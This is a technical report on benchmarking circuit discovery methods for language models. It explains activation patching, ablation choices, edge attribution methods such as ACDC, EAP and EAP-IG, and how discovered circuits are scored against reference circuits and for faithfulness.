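# Multi-task benchmarks for circuit discovery methods in language models

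## What a circuit is and how patching tests it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a neural network matter to its output and what each part does. Much of the work on language models looks for circuits, small subsets of a model's components and connections. Researchers claim that each circuit carries out one particular task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a gift. They found the first circuits by hand, over many rounds of experiment. Circuit discovery methods are algorithms that automate the search. Several now exist, and benchmarks compare them by running them on the same tasks and scoring the circuits they return. This report refers repeatedly to two benchmarks, InterpBench, a 2024 collection of 86 small models trained to contain known circuits, and the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB).

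### The model as a graph

These language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how well it would fit as the next one. Between input and output, each token position has a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back.

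Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between token positions. An MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward part of the network) then processes each position separately.

Every component adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embeddings, which are the numbers that stand for the input tokens, and the outputs of all components so far. A head in layer 9 therefore gets the output of a head in layer 2 directly. An edge is a connection from a component to a later component that takes in its output. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) lists the edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Each head has incoming edges from all components in earlier layers, each MLP block has those plus edges from the heads in its own layer, and the output has an edge from everything before it.

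That makes 156 components and, with the embeddings as one more source, 11,611 edges. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, work with about 32,000 edges in the same model because they count three inputs to each head: the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and the values, which determine what information it moves. Current models have more components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count 234 heads and MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B. Counting individual neurons inside the MLP blocks raises the number of nodes to between 229,376 and 350,208 in the models they study.

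A circuit is a subset of this graph. The graph doesn't show which edges matter for a given task, so researchers have to intervene on the running model and see how the output changes.

### One prompt and one patch

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". It can do this by collecting the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates and found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads.

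Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of 3.56 means the model rates the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Activation patching tests whether a component contributes to that difference. An activation is the value that a component outputs on a given input. Patching replaces it with the value from a counterfactual prompt, which is an altered version of the original. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) change only the second mention of the repeated name, replacing it with the other name: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". The right answer is now "John".

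Suppose the runs come out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| Original prompt, head A patched | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Original prompt, head B patched | 13 | 10 | 3 |

The experimenter runs the counterfactual prompt and stores every activation, then runs the original prompt but replaces head A's activation with the stored one. All later components compute from there as usual. The logit difference drops from 3 to 1. The two unpatched runs are 6 points apart, so this head accounts for a third of the gap. Patching head B lowers the logits of both names by 2, which leaves the difference unchanged. Head B may well help the model produce a name rather than some other word, but it has no part in choosing between the two names. Zhang and Nanda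 recommend the logit difference for this reason, since a head that raises the logits of all names equally does not change it.

Zhang and Nanda also found that measuring by probability can miss heads that the logit difference detects. GPT-2 small has two heads that push against the correct name. In the counterfactual runs, the correct name already had an average probability of only 0.03, which left almost no room to push it lower. Zhang and Nanda detected both heads with the logit difference but only one with probability. However, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the logit difference can grow either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. A patch that merely damages the model can therefore look like a helpful one, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

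The table shows patching from the counterfactual run into the original, which tests whether a component is necessary. Patching the other way, by restoring an original activation in the counterfactual run, tests whether the component is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component that works only if two earlier components both supply the right signal. Breaking either earlier component breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either signal is enough, restoring one component brings the behaviour back, but breaking only one has no effect. Real models have such redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. An unchanged output after a single patch is therefore weak evidence that the component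 was idle.

Patching can also target a single edge. Replacing head A's output changes what every later component receives. To patch only the edge from A to a later component C, the experimenter changes A's contribution to the sum that C takes in, while all other components still receive A's original output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that this disturbs far fewer pathways, making the result more specific. The main discovery methods are based on edge patching. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) patches edges one after another, while edge attribution patching (EAP) and its refinement EAP-IG estimate the individual effects of all edges at once.

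Patching can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. In the example above, Mary and John appear in the same positions in both prompts, so a head that records who is present outputs nearly the same value in both runs, and patching it has little effect. The choice of prompts therefore affects which heads researchers find. When Zhang and Nanda changed the repeated name, patching measured by logit difference found one of the three name-copying heads. When they instead changed the two names in the opening clause, almost every variant of patching found all three.

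### Removing everything outside the circuit

Patching one component at a time produces candidates for the circuit. Researchers then test a whole circuit by leaving it intact and removing the signal of everything else in the model. They call this removal ablation, and they have to decide what to put in the signal's place.

Suppose a head outputs a single number that is always near 10 when the next word should be a name, and that shifts slightly depending on the name. The output is 11 on the original prompt, 9 on the counterfactual, and 10 on average over many prompts. Zero ablation sets it to 0, mean ablation sets it to 10, and counterfactual ablation sets it to 9.

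Zero is the crudest choice. Wang and colleagues argue that it is arbitrary and that later components may depend on the usual level of about 10 as a constant, so removing that constant may make the model fail for reasons unrelated to choosing between names. They also found the results noisy in practice. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the averaged prompts and removes what varies, so the choice of prompts matters. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, and an average over IOI sentences would preserve that repetition, which the task depends on. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template to keep the grammar intact.

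The main argument for counterfactual ablation is that it uses a value the component really takes on some input. It removes the difference between two particular prompts and keeps everything they have in common. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) base the evaluations in their benchmark paper, *MIB*, on this method, but they note that the choice of counterfactual can change the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than naming the indirect object. Miller and colleagues similarly conclude that, for ablation in general, what a circuit has to do to pass depends on how the tester ablates the rest of the model.

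Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated and the prompts are run again. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated only the heads outside their circuit, leaving all the MLP blocks in place, and found that their 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference, about 3.10 out of 3.56. A circuit can be faithful and still leave out part of what the model does. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right name, did comparably well on the same measure, although the omitted heads plainly affect the output.

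### Why the methods need a shared test

Training produced the procedure by which GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary", so there is no specification to consult. The 26 heads are an experimental result that depends on the choice of templates, ablation and measure, and Wang and colleagues say they did not work out the role of the MLP blocks. There may not even be one right answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that each pairing of a model with a task has a single stable circuit.

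Without an answer key, researchers devised their own tests. Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven earlier works and found that no two were the same. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the heads outside their circuit. Conmy and colleagues ablated edges, using counterfactual values. Heimersheim and Janiak, who studied how a small model completes Python documentation, ran the counterfactual prompt and restored the circuit's original activations. The measures varied too. Conmy and colleagues list the logit difference for IOI, a difference in probability for a task about which year can follow another, and the negative log-probability of the right token for a task about repeated names. If one method's circuit keeps 90% of the behaviour in one set-up and another's keeps 80% in a different set-up, we can't tell which method is better, because the gap could come from the task, the ablation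 or the measure. Mueller and colleagues say they built a benchmark because researchers had mostly compared new methods with old ones through "ad hoc evaluations".

Without the true circuit of a trained model, a benchmark can score circuit discovery methods in two ways. The first is to compare each method's output with a reference circuit, either one that people worked out by hand or, as in InterpBench, one built into a model by training. The benchmark then counts how many correct edges the method found and how many wrong ones it added. The second is a behavioural score, which needs no reference circuit. It measures how faithful each method's circuits are, using the same prompts, ablation and metric for every method. MIB relies mainly on behavioural scores, but also includes one model with a known circuit.

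Either way, someone has to choose the tasks and write the prompts, and those choices limit what the results show. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, observe that circuit research never formally specifies a task such as "addition"; in practice the task is whatever the dataset contains. A reference circuit covers one task in one model, and a faithfulness score is an average over one collection of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results don't show how the model behaves on other prompts. For example, Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the IOI prompt, so that the intended recipient's name also occurs twice before the model has to supply it. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, and some of the heads behaved in a way that the analysis of the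 original templates did not cover.

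## How the discovery methods decide which connections matter

A circuit discovery method takes a model, a measure of its output such as the logit difference, and a set of prompts, usually with a counterfactual prompt for each. Some methods return a single circuit, but most score every edge or component, and the researcher then decides which to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes this two-stage procedure as typical. The methods differ mainly in how they work out what removing an edge would do to the output, and in how many model runs that takes.

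### Patching edges one at a time

The direct approach, exact edge activation patching, patches one edge, records the change in the logit difference, and restores the edge before patching the next. An edge's score is its average effect over all prompt pairs.

Exact edge patching measures the effect of each edge without approximation, but it needs a separate forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for every edge. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges, so a thousand prompt pairs take about 32 million runs. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes more compute. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week. They ran exact edge patching on only the two smallest of MIB's four language models, with fewer prompts than they used for the other methods.

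ACDC, from Conmy and colleagues, also patches edges one after another, but it does not restore an edge that turns out to be unimportant. It works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the whole graph as the circuit.
2. Take the output node and go through the edges that enter it. Give one edge its counterfactual value and compare the model's next-token probabilities with those of the intact model.
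3. If this moves the probabilities further from the intact model's by less than a threshold τ, drop the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Move to the next component back and repeat until the sweep reaches the inputs.

The comparison uses the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If the threshold τ is 0.01 and the current circuit's divergence is 0.200, ACDC drops an edge whose removal raises the divergence to 0.207 and keeps one whose removal raises it to 0.215. ACDC applies the threshold to each removal separately, so small increases can add up. A hundred removals that each raise the divergence by 0.007 raise it by 0.7 in total.

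ACDC never restores a dropped edge, so it tests each edge in a model that is already partly ablated, and the result can depend on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues tested edges from later layers first, and in one of their tasks the order changed the outcome. The result also depends on the measure. When they used the logit difference on IOI, ACDC dropped the heads that push against the correct name, because removing such a head raises the logit difference and so doesn't count as a loss. With the KL divergence, ACDC found these heads only at very small thresholds. Each run gives only one circuit, so getting a larger or smaller one requires another run with a different τ.

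Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, describe the compute ACDC needs as growing exponentially with the number of nodes. This seems to be an overestimate. The published algorithm tests each edge at most once, so the number of passes grows with the number of edges, which is roughly proportional to the square of the number of components. That is still many passes, and they have to run in sequence because each test depends on earlier results.

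### Estimating every edge from gradients

Syed and colleagues' edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these separate tests with an estimate. It uses gradients, which show how fast the output measure would change if a given number inside the model changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all of these numbers.

Take an edge from component u to a later component v. Let $z_u$ be u's output on the original prompt, $z'_u$ its output on the counterfactual prompt, $i_v$ the input to v, and $m$ the output measure. The EAP score is

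$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial i_v}$$

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. The score is the change in the signal multiplied by the slope, which gives the change in $m$ that patching the edge should cause. (Papers differ on the sign. Here a negative score means that patching the edge lowers the measure, so the edge helps.) The outputs are lists of numbers, so the multiplication is a dot product. If patching changes u's output by (−2, 0.5) and the slopes at v are (0.4, 0.2), the score is −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7, a predicted fall of 0.7 in the logit difference.

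EAP scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. The forward passes, one on each prompt, supply the differences in output, and the backward pass supplies the slopes. Researchers can use the same formula to score the whole component u by taking the gradient at u's output instead of v's input. Conmy and colleagues had already compared ACDC with the Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), an older method that ranks components, keeps the top-ranked ones and prunes the rest.

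EAP's weakness is that it assumes a constant slope between the original value and the counterfactual one. Syed and colleagues compared its estimates with exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The two sets of scores matched only weakly (R² = 0.27), and EAP appeared to overstate effects about twofold, based on the line of best fit.

EAP can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose the output is min(a, 1), where a is the value an edge carries. If a is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, patching the edge changes the output from 1 to 0. But at a = 3 the signal is saturated, meaning it is so far above 1 that a small change in a does not affect the output. The slope there is 0, so EAP multiplies the change of −3 in a by 0 and gives the edge a score of 0.

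Edge attribution patching (EAP) cannot use KL divergence as its measure. On the unpatched original prompt, the model's divergence from itself is 0, the lowest possible value, so every slope is zero and every edge gets the same score.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. Let $e$ and $e'$ be the input embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts. With $Z$ steps, the score is

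$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{k=1}^{Z} \left. \frac{\partial m}{\partial i_v} \right|_{e' + \frac{k}{Z}(e - e')}$$

The last step, k = Z, is the original prompt itself, so EAP-IG with a single step is EAP. With five steps, and with a moving in a straight line from 0 to 3, the example looks like this:

| Step | Value of a | Output, min(a, 1) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
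| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1 | 0 |

The average slope is 0.2, and 0.2 × −3 gives a score of −0.6. Ten steps give −0.9, a hundred give −0.99, and the score approaches the true −1 as the steps become finer. Two steps would land on 1.5 and 3, both on the flat part, and give 0 again. In Hanna and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on one of three tasks. All the larger numbers of steps they tried did similarly well, and they settled on five.

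EAP-IG has two main variants. The formula above is EAP-IG-inputs, which blends the embeddings of the two prompts and lets the model compute everything after that. Each blend serves all edges, so the number of passes is proportional to Z, and five steps require five forward and backward passes to compute the slopes. EAP-IG-activations, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead blends a component's stored outputs from the two prompts. It has to do this one layer at a time, because changing an early layer would alter the values being set in a later one. The number of passes is therefore proportional to Z times the number of layers, or about 60 for five steps on the 12 layers of GPT-2 small.

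The table describes the activations variant, where a moves in a straight line. In the inputs variant, a takes whatever values the earlier layers produce from a blended prompt, and all the other activations change too, so using more steps doesn't necessarily bring the scores closer to the result of patching one edge. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with exact patching than EAP's did, with correlations above 0.8 on every task. But EAP-IG's typical error was hardly smaller, and EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to the exact one. EAP-IG's ranking was generally closer only among about the top 50 edges. Most edges barely affect the task, so a method can rank them badly and still find a good circuit.

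Other work corrects the slope without extra steps. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) offers a second-order correction, according to its title. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the form of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an established technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The method, relevance patching, treats parts of the computation as constants during the backward pass. In an attention head, for instance, it fixes the weights that determine how much the head takes from each position. In an activation function that multiplies its input x by a factor depending on x, it fixes that factor.

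The same treatment works on the saturated edge. At a = 3 the output is 1, which is a multiplied by 1/3. Holding the 1/3 fixed gives a score of −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct because the output falls to zero when a does. If the counterfactual value were 1.5 instead, patching would not change the output, so the correct score would be 0. EAP would give 0, but the fixed factor would give −0.5.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how closely attribution patching and relevance patching approximate exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs. For the outputs of the MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Relevance patching needs the same three passes as EAP, though in these experiments it scored components rather than edges. Its scores also differ from those of EAP-IG. Li and Subramani found an average rank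 correlation of only 0.36 between the two methods' component scores on the same example.

### Learning a mask

Another family of methods trains a mask while keeping the model's weights fixed. The mask assigns each component or edge a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the original signal passes unchanged, at 0 the ablated value replaces it, and values in between mix the two. The training objective penalises both large mask values and departures from the full model's behaviour. A researcher sets the balance between these penalties, and a heavier penalty on the mask gives a smaller circuit.

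Subnetwork probing learns such a mask over components. It was first used to look for linguistic information in a model's hidden states, with ablated values set to zero. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits by training on the KL divergence and blending in counterfactual activations, then rounding each mask value to 0 or 1. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) applies masks to edges instead. It scales the method to CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters, but this required 32 H100 GPUs. The paper acknowledges that EAP is faster on small datasets and suggests running it first to narrow the search. Syed and colleagues also recommend running EAP before ACDC.

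A circuit has to include an edge or leave it out, so mask values are rounded to 0 or 1, which can remove an edge that the output depends on. In the min(a, 1) example, a mask value of 1/3 lowers a from 3 to 1 and leaves the output at 1. The penalty on the mask pushes the value down to 1/3 without changing the output, and it can settle there. Rounding then turns 1/3 into 0, which removes the edge and changes the output to 0.

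Li and Janson designed uniform gradient sampling (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024) to avoid such partial values. Each edge has a probability θ of belonging to the circuit. At every training step, the method draws a mask value for each edge, usually 0 or 1 but occasionally a random number in between. With θ = 0.9, 85.5% of draws give 1, 5.5% give 0, and the other 9% give a number chosen uniformly between 0 and 1.

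These in-between draws supply the gradient. If α is the mask value, then a = 3α, and the output rises with slope 3 while α is below 1/3 and is flat above that. Over evenly spread draws the slope averages 1, which equals the fall in the output when the edge goes from fully open to fully closed. EAP-IG-activations computes the same kind of average using evenly spaced points. Uniform gradient sampling, however, randomly sets most of the other edges fully on or fully off while it measures this one, so training accounts for combinations of edges.

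The amount of compute needed depends on how long training runs, but memory can be more limiting. Mueller and colleagues could not fit uniform gradient sampling for their larger models on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, even with one prompt at a time. The results depend on the sparsity penalty, which they chose by testing six values on a validation set.

### Methods that need no counterfactual prompts

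Information flow routes, a method from Ferrando and Voita, involves no intervention on the model at all. It looks at the summed input to a component and measures how close each earlier component's contribution comes to that sum. In the version that Mueller and colleagues use, the importance of an edge from u to v is

$$\text{imp}(u, v) = \frac{\max(\|i_v\|_1 - \|z_u - i_v\|_1,\ 0)}{\sum_{u'} \max(\|i_v\|_1 - \|z_{u'} - i_v\|_1,\ 0)}$$

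where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values in a list. Suppose v receives (4, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0) from three components, for a total input of (4, 2), whose absolute values sum to 6. The three contributions differ from the total by 1, 4 and 7. Subtracting these from 6 gives 5, 2 and −1, and the formula replaces the −1 with 0. The importances are therefore 5/7, 2/7 and 0.

Computing these scores takes only the activations from an ordinary run. But a component that contributes a lot may not matter to the task. It could send the same strong signal on every prompt and score high without helping to distinguish "Mary" from "John". The third component in the example pushes against the total and scores 0, even if that push affects the answer.

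Contextual decomposition follows one part of a signal through the network. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to transformers. The method splits an activation into a relevant part, often its deviation from the average over some set of prompts, and a remainder. Fixed equations then carry the split through each layer. Suppose an attention head multiplies 2 by 3, where 2 splits into 1.5 relevant and 0.5 remainder, and 3 splits into 1 relevant and 2 remainder. Only 1.5 × 1 counts as relevant, and the other 4.5 goes to the remainder. Assigning the mixed terms (1.5 × 2 and 0.5 × 1) to the remainder is a convention, and a different convention would change the scores. The method uses no gradients or training, and Hsu and colleagues report runtimes of seconds where ACDC often took hours.

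*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases instead of counterfactuals, which makes the prompts easier to prepare. For each prompt, the method takes the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights and averages it over several paraphrases, so that the effects of wording tend to cancel. It collects these averages over many prompts and, separately for the attention and MLP weights in each layer, uses a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. A head or MLP weight matrix scores highly if it has a large share of those directions for its size, and if the gradients in its part of the layer point the same way across prompts. The method does not solve saturation, because the weights that produce *a* in the min(*a*, 1) example would still have a gradient of zero, as they do under EAP.

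### From scores to a circuit

Most of these methods yield a list of scored edges, and the simplest way to make a circuit is to keep the top n. The trouble is that the top edges may not connect. Suppose the four highest scores are these:

| Edge | Size of score |
|---|---|
| A to C | 0.9 |
| D to E | 0.8 |
| C to output | 0.3 |
| E to output | 0.1 |

The two highest-scoring edges are A to C and D to E, but neither connects directly to the output. Researchers usually prune such dead ends, which here leaves an empty circuit. Greedy selection avoids this by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. It therefore adds C to output first and then A to C.

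Greedy selection guarantees that every chosen component has a path to the output, but not that it has one from the inputs. Hanna and colleagues found this problem with EAP on subject-verb agreement, the task of choosing a verb that matches a singular or plural subject. EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, which a faithful circuit needs, and better selection can't make up for a bad score on such an edge. Many of the selected heads had no incoming edges, and at 100 and 200 edges pruning removed the entire circuit.

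Mueller and colleagues select the n highest-scoring edges for every method except information flow routes. In that method, the scores of the edges entering each component add up to 1, so edges into a component with three incoming edges score higher on average than edges into one with a hundred, whatever their effect on the task. Because these scores are comparable only between edges into the same component, Mueller and colleagues use greedy selection for this method.

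The researcher also has to decide whether to keep edges that work against the right answer. Ranking edges by absolute value keeps them because they are part of what the model does. Ranking by helpfulness leaves them out and tends to give a circuit that performs the task better, sometimes better than the full model. Mueller and colleagues rank by helpfulness when they score performance and by absolute value when they score how closely a circuit matches the model.

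According to Rai and colleagues, researchers generally keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%, on prompts not used in the search. Some later work focuses on this selection stage. For example, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) replaces greedy selection with integer linear programming, which looks for the best connected set as a whole.

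### Edges that matter only together

Even exact scores for single edges can give the wrong circuit. In a variant of the earlier example, two edges carry a and b, both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and the output is min(a + b, 1). Either edge alone is enough to keep the output at 1, so exact patching of just one changes nothing and both edges score 0. Patching both takes the output to 0, so a researcher who discards every edge with a score of 0 loses the whole behaviour. If the output instead needs both signals, as in min(a, b), patching either edge or both lowers the output by 1, so the separate scores add up to twice the real effect.

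EAP gives both edges in the redundant pair a score of 0, because the slope at a + b = 2 is zero. EAP-IG-activations also gives 0, because it varies a while b stays at 1, so the output never changes. EAP-IG-inputs lowers both signals together. With five steps, their sum takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is nonzero only at the first two, so each edge scores −0.4. This score is wrong as an estimate of the effect of patching one edge, but it is more useful than 0 for building a circuit. This may help explain why exact edge patching is not always the best method in practice.

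When either of two edges is enough to preserve the output, ACDC would remove whichever it tests first. Removing the second would then damage the output, so ACDC would keep it. The resulting circuit works but is missing half of the mechanism, and which half depends on the order of the tests. A learned mask has a similar bias, because keeping both edges increases the sparsity penalty without improving the circuit's behaviour.

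The main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit and their backups are redundant in this way. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that patching the main heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.14, while patching the backups lowered it by 0.74. By that measure, the backups look more important than the heads they back up. When they also held randomly chosen later components at their original values, so that these could not compensate, the order reversed, with drops of 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

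A model with 144 heads has 2^144 subsets of heads, too many to test them all. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets to test. It gives each head an adjustable score, draws random sets that favour high-scoring heads, and patches all the heads in a set together. Gradients then raise the scores of heads in sets that do more damage when patched. The sets start large to reveal effects that appear only when several heads are patched together. In the min(a + b, 1) example, patching a set containing both signals would show the full loss of 1. The sets shrink during training to separate the heads that matter from those that were only in the same sets.

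The number of passes depends on how many training steps the researcher allows and does not grow with the number of heads. The final ranking comes from gradients recorded during training, which are then rescaled and clipped. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe these adjustments as engineering choices rather than consequences of the theory.

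## Scoring against a circuit already known

Researchers score a discovery method against a reference circuit by checking how well it sorts the model's edges into those inside the circuit and those outside. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods this way. Earlier researchers had traced most of the reference circuits they used by hand.

### Human-found circuits as the answer key

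A method that returns more edges finds more of the reference circuit but also adds more wrong edges. Conmy and colleagues therefore ran each method at many settings, from strict to lenient, and recorded two rates for each setting. The true-positive rate is the share of reference edges that the method found, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting one rate against the other gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it (AUROC) summarizes the method's performance across settings. For a method that scores every edge, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random ranking gets about 0.5.

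Suppose a model has ten edges, two of them in the reference circuit, and a method ranks those two first and third. Pairing each circuit edge with each of the eight other edges gives 16 pairs. The first-ranked edge ranks above all eight non-circuit edges and the third-ranked edge ranks above seven, so the circuit edge ranks higher in 15 of the 16 pairs, and the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

Conmy and colleagues had reference circuits for five tasks:

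| Task | Model | Example input | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | A sentence in which John gives something to Mary | "Mary" |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" | Any two-digit number above 17 |
| Docstring | Four-layer model without MLP blocks | A Python function with half-written documentation | The next argument's name |
| Proportion | Compiled from a program | a, x, b, x | 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 (the share of x's so far) |
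| Reverse | Compiled from a program | 0, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |

A compiler called Tracr generated the last two models' weights directly from a program, without any training, so there is little doubt about what their circuits are.

ACDC had a higher AUROC than subnetwork probing and HISP on IOI, Greater-Than and Reverse. In one run on Greater-Than it kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had identified by hand. But the results depended heavily on the ablation method and the output measure. ACDC did poorly on both compiled models with counterfactual ablation, but recovered their circuits perfectly with zero ablation at any threshold above zero. This is probably because a program such as Reverse relies on token positions, which are the same in the original and counterfactual prompts, so patching the edges that carry them changes nothing. ACDC did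 well on Docstring when it used that task's own measure instead of the KL divergence, but switching to the logit difference on IOI made its results worse.

Syed and colleagues scored EAP against the same known circuits for IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than when they introduced it. EAP had the highest AUROC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence had the highest on the third. They concluded that EAP was better overall and used a fraction of the compute. They also noted that the test works only for tasks that people already understand, and that imperfections in human-found circuits add noise to the scores.

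### Overlap and faithfulness

A circuit can share most of its parts with the reference circuit and still fail at the task, because one missing edge may be essential. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuits were not always faithful, even though their nodes overlapped heavily with those of circuits found by humans.

They therefore dropped overlap and compared methods by faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement, gender bias (following "The nurse said that" with "she"), naming a capital's country, and hypernymy (naming the category a thing belongs to, such as following "diamonds, and other" with "gems"). They looked for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges that kept at least 85% of its performance.

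EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task, but the size of the gap varied. It was about 0.1 on Greater-Than for small circuits, at least 0.2 on capitals, and larger on subject-verb agreement and hypernymy. On IOI, both methods levelled off at around 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits built from exact patching scores soon passed 0.8. A comparison on IOI alone would have missed most of the difference between EAP and EAP-IG.

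Hanna and colleagues then tested how well the overlap between circuits predicts faithfulness across tasks. They added three tasks that they expected to resemble the others: Greater-Than with prices, Greater-Than with number sequences, and naming a country's capital. For each of the nine tasks, they took the smallest circuit that was at least 85% faithful and ran it on the other eight. If the model solves two tasks with the same mechanism, each task's circuit should work on the other task. They measured overlap as the number of nodes or edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. For example, two five-node circuits that share three nodes have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43.

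Overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated across the pairs of tasks, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. Much of that correlation comes from easy cases, since most pairs of circuits shared few edges and, as expected, failed on each other's tasks. The hypernymy circuit and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both numbers. The hypernymy circuit probably did better because it is much larger. The price and sequence versions of Greater-Than had a similar node overlap, 0.64, and each circuit worked well on the other's task.

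Overlap may still help check completeness, because comparing a faithful circuit with a complete reference circuit would show what the faithful one leaves out. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge this use but doubt that circuits found by humans are reliable enough for it.

### Errors in the answer key

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested the reference circuits themselves. They took the five from the table above and added one for induction, the task of continuing a sequence that has occurred before, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". They asked three things of each circuit:

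- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as to fall short of it. The test allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** After ablating the circuit, the score of what remains should bear no relation to the full model's score from prompt to prompt. If it does, some of the information needed for the task lies outside the circuit.
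- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should change the circuit's score by more than removing a useless edge does. To get useless edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Reverse (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
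| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

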